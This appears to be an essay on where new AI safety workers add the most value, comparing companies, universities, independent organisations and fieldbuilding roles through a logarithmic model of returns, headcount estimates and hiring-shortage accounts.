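The people who most clearly changed a company's decision were senior, acted in large numbers or had damaging documents. A new engineer usually has none of these advantages. Her signature on a letter like *Pacing the Frontier* would add less than 0.1% to the total, though she might encourage friends to sign. If a company would give in once 300 employees threatened to leave, her threat would matter only if about 299 others were ready to join her.

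She probably has a better chance of influencing the company through the work it hired her to do. Suppose she tests models before release and has a 5% chance each year of finding a serious fault that her colleagues would have missed. If there is a 40% chance that managers would delay the release because of it, she has a 2% chance of causing a delay that year. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why she needs to know how good the other testers are and whether managers act on what they find. An outside evaluator would probably have less chance of finding the fault, but might be able to publish it if the company did nothing.

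Her influence could grow. 80,000 Hours thinks criticism from a high performer is usually more powerful, and suggests that employees spend almost all their working time doing their jobs well. Someone who joins to change decisions may therefore have to wait years, while her own views shift and the company releases more models. Before accepting an offer, she could ask the team for an example of a launch that its work delayed, and ask who had the authority to delay it.

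## Which route is short of people

One more person often does more good where few people work. A tester on a team of forty may spend a month finding a fault that a colleague would have found the next day, which is less likely on a team of four. Someone with offers from several kinds of employer therefore has reason to ask which of them is short of staff.

A simple way to model this is to assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount of value. Growing from 100 people to 200 then does as much good as growing from 400 to 800, although the second change takes four times as many recruits. If n people work on a route, its value is

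k × ln(n),

where k is larger for routes that matter more. The next person adds about k ÷ n.

Suppose that two routes matter equally, and that 100 people work on one and 400 on the other. The next person adds four times as much on the smaller route, so its multiplier in the earlier example would be four times as high. A newcomer should join the larger route only if she would fit in there more than four times as well. If the larger route mattered four times as much, the two effects would cancel out and she could choose by fit alone.

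### When the smaller route is the worse choice

The calculation assumes that a small group can make good use of a newcomer. Suppose the smaller route consists of 10 managers who each supervise nine people and have no time for a tenth. A junior researcher who joins anyway might do only a fifth as much useful work as she would with a manager. She would then add 0.8 times as much there as on the larger route, not four times as much, so she should join the larger one.

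An experienced manager should do the opposite. If nine good candidates are waiting for a supervisor, her arrival lets the smaller route grow from 100 people to 110, which adds about 38 times as much as one more contributor on the larger route. A route can therefore be very short of managers even when most of its applicants would add little.

The result can also change if colleagues make one another more productive, because the total value may then rise faster than a logarithm. The table compares what the next person adds on the two routes under different assumptions.

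| How total value grows with the number of people, n | Value of the next person on the smaller route, divided by her value on the larger |
|---|---|
| ln(n) | 4 |
| √n | 2 |
| n | 1 |
| n^1.5 | 0.5 |

If colleagues help one another enough for the last row to apply, the crowded route is twice as good. Nobody seems to have measured which row fits safety research. It probably depends on the work, since a theorist may need only two or three good critics, while a team that monitors all of a company's agents can divide the job among dozens of people.

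### How many people work on each route

The most detailed count of the field, from September 2025, includes about 620 full-time staff in technical safety work and 490 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. Its compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had. The same person's total for 2022 was 400. The table sorts the technical staff by employer.

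| Employer | Technical safety staff, September 2025 | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 90 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 |
| Universities | 130 | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| Government bodies | 50 | UK AI Security Institute 50 |
| Independent organisations, start-ups and training programmes | 350 | METR 31, Goodfire 29 |

These figures are rough. The list includes Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It places Krueger's group at Cambridge, although he had moved to Montreal. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said the centre had about 18 technical safety staff, not 10. He thought the count missed many academics who work on safety without calling it that, and some Chinese groups. The compiler based the company figures partly on published research agendas and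 papers, and accepted that this could leave out people who spend some of their time on safety.

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, published a much higher figure for the companies in March 2026. They had declined to tell her how many safety staff they employed, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to find out. According to Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees.

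Anthropic had 119 of the 373. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary of the column, puts OpenAI at about 200 and xAI at two or three, which would leave around 50 for Google DeepMind. Glass.ai's figures are three times September's for Anthropic and about 13 times September's for OpenAI, increases that six months of hiring can't plausibly explain. Glass.ai used a much broader definition, which covered security and users' mental health and included people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low, but none offered a better number.

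On the logarithmic model, which route needs people most depends on which count is used. With the September figures, the next person adds nearly four times as much at a company as at an independent organisation, because only 90 people work at the companies. With Glass.ai's count of 373 at the companies, the next person adds about the same at either, and almost three times as much at a university. Neither comparison is fair, because Glass.ai counted many people whose equivalents outside the companies are missing from the September list. The 350 people counted at independent organisations also include staff at start-ups that sell products and people who run training programmes, so the number of researchers there is below 350.

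### What counts as safety research in academia

The count for universities depends even more on definitions. According to one argument from the early 2020s, academia contributes far more to AI safety than a count of dedicated safety groups would suggest. Much ordinary AI research makes current systems more reliable or easier to understand, and some of it will help with more powerful systems later. Even if only a small part is relevant, academia is so large that the total could match everything done by people who set out to work on AI safety.

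The person who made this argument estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He assumed that their relevant work was worth 80% less per unit than work aimed directly at the problem, but still concluded that academia's contribution was probably of the same order as the dedicated field's, and possibly larger.

To see how sensitive this is, take 90,000 academics. If a share s of their work is relevant and each relevant unit counts for a fifth, they are equivalent to

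90,000 × s × 0.2

dedicated researchers. That exceeds the 130 people in the university groups listed in 2025 if s is above about 0.7%. With s at 2% it comes to 360 people, which would raise the university total to 490 and make universities the most crowded of the three routes.

Commenters mostly disputed the discount. One thought that doing research for another reason might reduce its value by only a tenth, but would not have been very surprised if it reduced it by 98%. At 98%, more than 7% of all academic AI research would have to be relevant to outweigh the 130. Another believed that alignment needs people who concentrate on it, and guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He pointed out that the nine useful academic results listed in the original argument came from two decades, and he named two results from a single year in the dedicated field that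 seemed more important.

They also disagreed about particular subjects. A commenter who was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics said that robustness was not neglected, because companies already had enormous commercial reasons to make their systems robust. The same commenter believed that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions does little to show how the models work. Someone else objected that mathematically proving a program correct can't help much until somebody can specify what "aligned" means. The person who made the original argument later wrote that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound.

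Adjacent research almost certainly helps, though nobody can say how much. But for someone choosing a job, the number of academics who do adjacent work matters less than what she would work on herself. If a thousand professors already study robustness, a new student who joins them adds little, while a student at the same university who studies how large groups of AI agents behave may have hardly any competition. Crowding depends on the topic as much as on the employer, and academics have more freedom than most people to choose a topic few others study.

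### Whether too many researchers choose Anthropic

The most specific claim about overcrowding comes from Mark Xu's *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, which seems to date from late 2024. Xu argues that more safety researchers should consider Google DeepMind. He thinks Google could well end up with the most capable models, since it has plenty of talent and owns its computers. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, and might struggle if its supplier decided to compete with it. If Google builds the most powerful systems, the strength of Google DeepMind's safety department will matter a great deal.

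Xu also suggests that more researchers may join Anthropic than would be best for the world, because its stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place to work. He had heard that many join without considering Google DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence. Google DeepMind had recently opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, which removed one practical reason for preferring Anthropic.

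Xu admits that safety staff at Google DeepMind have to deal with more politics and bureaucracy, and might get less research done. That would be a strong reason not to work there if most of a researcher's impact came from her own findings, but he doubts that it does. Someone replied that if influence on the company is what matters, a much larger and more bureaucratic organisation is also much harder to influence.

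Another commenter, who had spent at least tens of hours studying how to influence Google DeepMind and Anthropic, thought Google DeepMind was beyond repair. They believed Anthropic's safety culture was not yet good enough either but might become so, and that having one good company would be very valuable. Others defended Google DeepMind. One thought it had done more than Anthropic on international coordination, although Google has the final say over what it does. Two of the friendliest replies came from people who were also recruiting for Google DeepMind's safety team.

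The headcounts give Xu some support. In the September count, Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff and Google DeepMind had 30. In Glass.ai's count, Anthropic had perhaps 119 and Google DeepMind 50. If the two companies matter equally, the next person adds between 1.3 and 2.4 times as much at Google DeepMind as at Anthropic. A better fit or a better manager could easily outweigh that difference.

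A small safety team is a reason to join only if the employer would act on the team's work. Without that condition, the same reasoning would make xAI the best choice by far. If it has three safety staff, the next person there adds about 40 times as much as at Anthropic. Few people would accept that conclusion, because the company's leaders may not want more than three safety staff, in which case a fourth would probably achieve little.

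In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to measure the companies' priorities by their publications. He used an AI model to judge from the titles whether 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. The share of safety work was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, and he concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation mostly to its work around 2023.

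Finke's method can't support that conclusion. One reader pointed out that he had not searched a separate website where Anthropic puts many safety posts, and Finke agreed to add them. Another pointed out that the companies publish very little of their work on making models more capable, so the safety share of their publications is a poor measure of the safety share of their effort. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look small.

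Xu thinks the choice between Google DeepMind and Anthropic probably matters less than the choice between working at an AI company and working elsewhere, because joining a company strengthens it and might damage a person's later career. Neither reason is about where people are scarce, and he doesn't claim that organisations like METR and Redwood Research are shorter of people than Google DeepMind.

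### Too few jobs or too few applicants

A route can be short of people because too few suitable candidates apply, or because it lacks the money or managers to take them on. More applicants help only with the first problem. In 2023, the founder of a new safety organisation argued that the field had the second. He had far more good applicants than places in his hiring round, and he saw companies, nonprofits and training programmes turn away excellent people.

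He guessed that the number of people who could make a useful contribution within a month was about twice the number of places. If he included those who would need up to six months and a decent mentor, it was about 20 times. He proposed starting more organisations, with donors giving groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year. He thought little would be lost if most of the groups failed, since many members would otherwise have done no safety research and could move to other organisations afterwards.

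People told him that the field lacked research leaders and mentors more than it lacked organisations. He answered that a new group could begin by repeating or extending other people's work, and that its members would learn to lead by doing it. Many experienced mentors worked at the big companies, where they had little reason to take on more juniors. He answered the objection that a few exceptional researchers do most of the useful work by saying that nobody can identify them in advance. He admitted that he had no solid method for his estimates and that founding an organisation had biased him.

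Some of what he wanted has happened. The September 2025 count includes 30 groups founded since the start of 2023, which together have about 240 staff, including 50 at the UK AI Security Institute. But he hoped the field would grow tenfold every two years. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take 12 years.

Training has grown much faster than employment. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support new entrants, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships (short training posts, usually with a mentor) in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Growth of 21% across all of the roughly 1,100 jobs in the 2025 count would add about 230. Some fellows will return to a degree, and the count misses some jobs, but many trained people will still compete for each opening.

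Employers still say they can't find staff. Beth Barnes sees hiring as the main limit on METR's output. In August 2026 she told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed, according to an account of the interview on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR was offering up to $503,000 a year. It had 35 staff, only four more than in the September count, and Barnes wanted many times that number. A month later, Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* described the shortage of independent evaluators as METR's most immediate concern.

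Both accounts can be true because they are about different people. 80,000 Hours says that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. Suppose that 500 people apply for a job at METR and five are good enough, but all five take offers elsewhere. METR would still have a vacancy after turning down 495 people who wanted the job. Another good candidate would be extremely valuable, but another weak one would only take up the recruiters' time.

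Replaceability therefore matters little for the rare good candidate, especially if METR would otherwise leave the post empty, but it matters a lot for a junior applicant who narrowly beats dozens of others.

Companies compete for the same experienced people. In May 2026 OpenAI advertised a research job studying the risks of self-improving AI systems, paying $295,000 to $445,000, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. METR's top salary is higher, though OpenAI may add shares. High pay suggests that suitable people are scarce on both routes, but it doesn't show where they are scarcer, because a rich company can offer more even when its need is smaller.

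Figures on funding by route are even harder to find than headcounts. In 2023 the main charitable funders probably gave AI safety high tens of millions of dollars. LawZero's recent government funding alone is larger than that. 80,000 Hours thought a stock market listing by Anthropic could bring a surge of donations. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that the listing took place in November 2026 and that Jacob Coxon has pledged to donate his shares.

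Most such donations would presumably go to nonprofits and universities, since Anthropic doesn't need them. If the money comes, independent organisations will be able to pay for more jobs, and people who can do those jobs or supervise others will become more valuable there. Junior applicants will benefit only if some of the new money pays for managers.

It would also help to know where trainees end up working. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs, but it doesn't break these down by type of employer. In 2023 some MATS graduates were struggling to find full-time work, according to the founder who wanted more organisations. A programme that sent nine-tenths of its graduates to companies would affect crowding quite differently from one that sent them to universities,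 so programmes could help applicants by publishing each year where their graduates work.

### Jobs outside research

80,000 Hours thinks the worst shortage is in fieldbuilding, which supports researchers on every route through work such as running fellowships, managing research projects and deciding on grants. Kairos and Constellation expect 2,000 fellows to train for research in 2026 and only about 300 to train for anything else. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of a fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Kairos runs a programme for people who want to start university groups, but most participants so far have gone into research.

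The counts of 2,000 researchers and 300 organisers don't prove a shortage of organisers by themselves. If the field needs ten researchers for every organiser, 300 is too many. The hiring story is better evidence because it compares applicants with an actual vacancy, but it covers only one. When a former researcher who had become an organiser made a similar case in a forum post, two readers asked how competitive organising jobs are, but nobody supplied figures. The two readers suspected that these jobs might be just as competitive as research jobs, since people without a technical background can apply too.

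80,000 Hours also argues that one fieldbuilder can produce several researchers. It reasons that if BlueDot's courses made each of those 1,000 people 10% more likely to join the field, the organisation is responsible for the equivalent of about 100 careers, or about 14 for each of its seven team members. If the courses raised the chance by only 1%, each team member is responsible for about 1.4 careers, spread over the years since 2021, which is not obviously better than doing the research oneself. The percentage is a guess, because many people who take an AI safety course were already planning to work in the field.

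The people who make this argument have an interest in it. 80,000 Hours is a fieldbuilding organisation and names itself as an example, Kairos and Constellation need to hire such staff, and the former researcher was describing a career move that had gone well for him. But they also know better than anyone how hard these jobs are to fill, and 80,000 Hours is open about the disadvantages. It says that fieldbuilding usually pays less than technical work and offers weaker career capital outside AI safety, and that moving from research into fieldbuilding is easier than moving the other way.

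Some fieldbuilding could make the shortage of jobs worse. Another introductory course, for example, produces more beginners who will compete with the 2,000 fellows. Someone who manages researchers well, or founds an organisation that can employ them, helps the field employ more people who are already trained. 80,000 Hours says managers are so scarce that researchers with no particular talent for management sometimes end up managing others. A good manager is useful at a university, a nonprofit or a company.

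Wiblin instead wants more investigative journalists, campaigners and people who can explain what AI companies are doing and why it is wrong, as well as more staff who object from inside. Most of that work must be done independently of the companies, and little of it requires a technical degree.

The balance may soon shift again. On 30 November 2026, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez urged listeners to 80,000 Hours' podcast to move into AI safety at once, arguing that 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference. If thousands do, many will be experienced professionals who are new to the field. Those who have run a team elsewhere may be what small organisations lack, but the rest will need training when managers have the least time to provide it.
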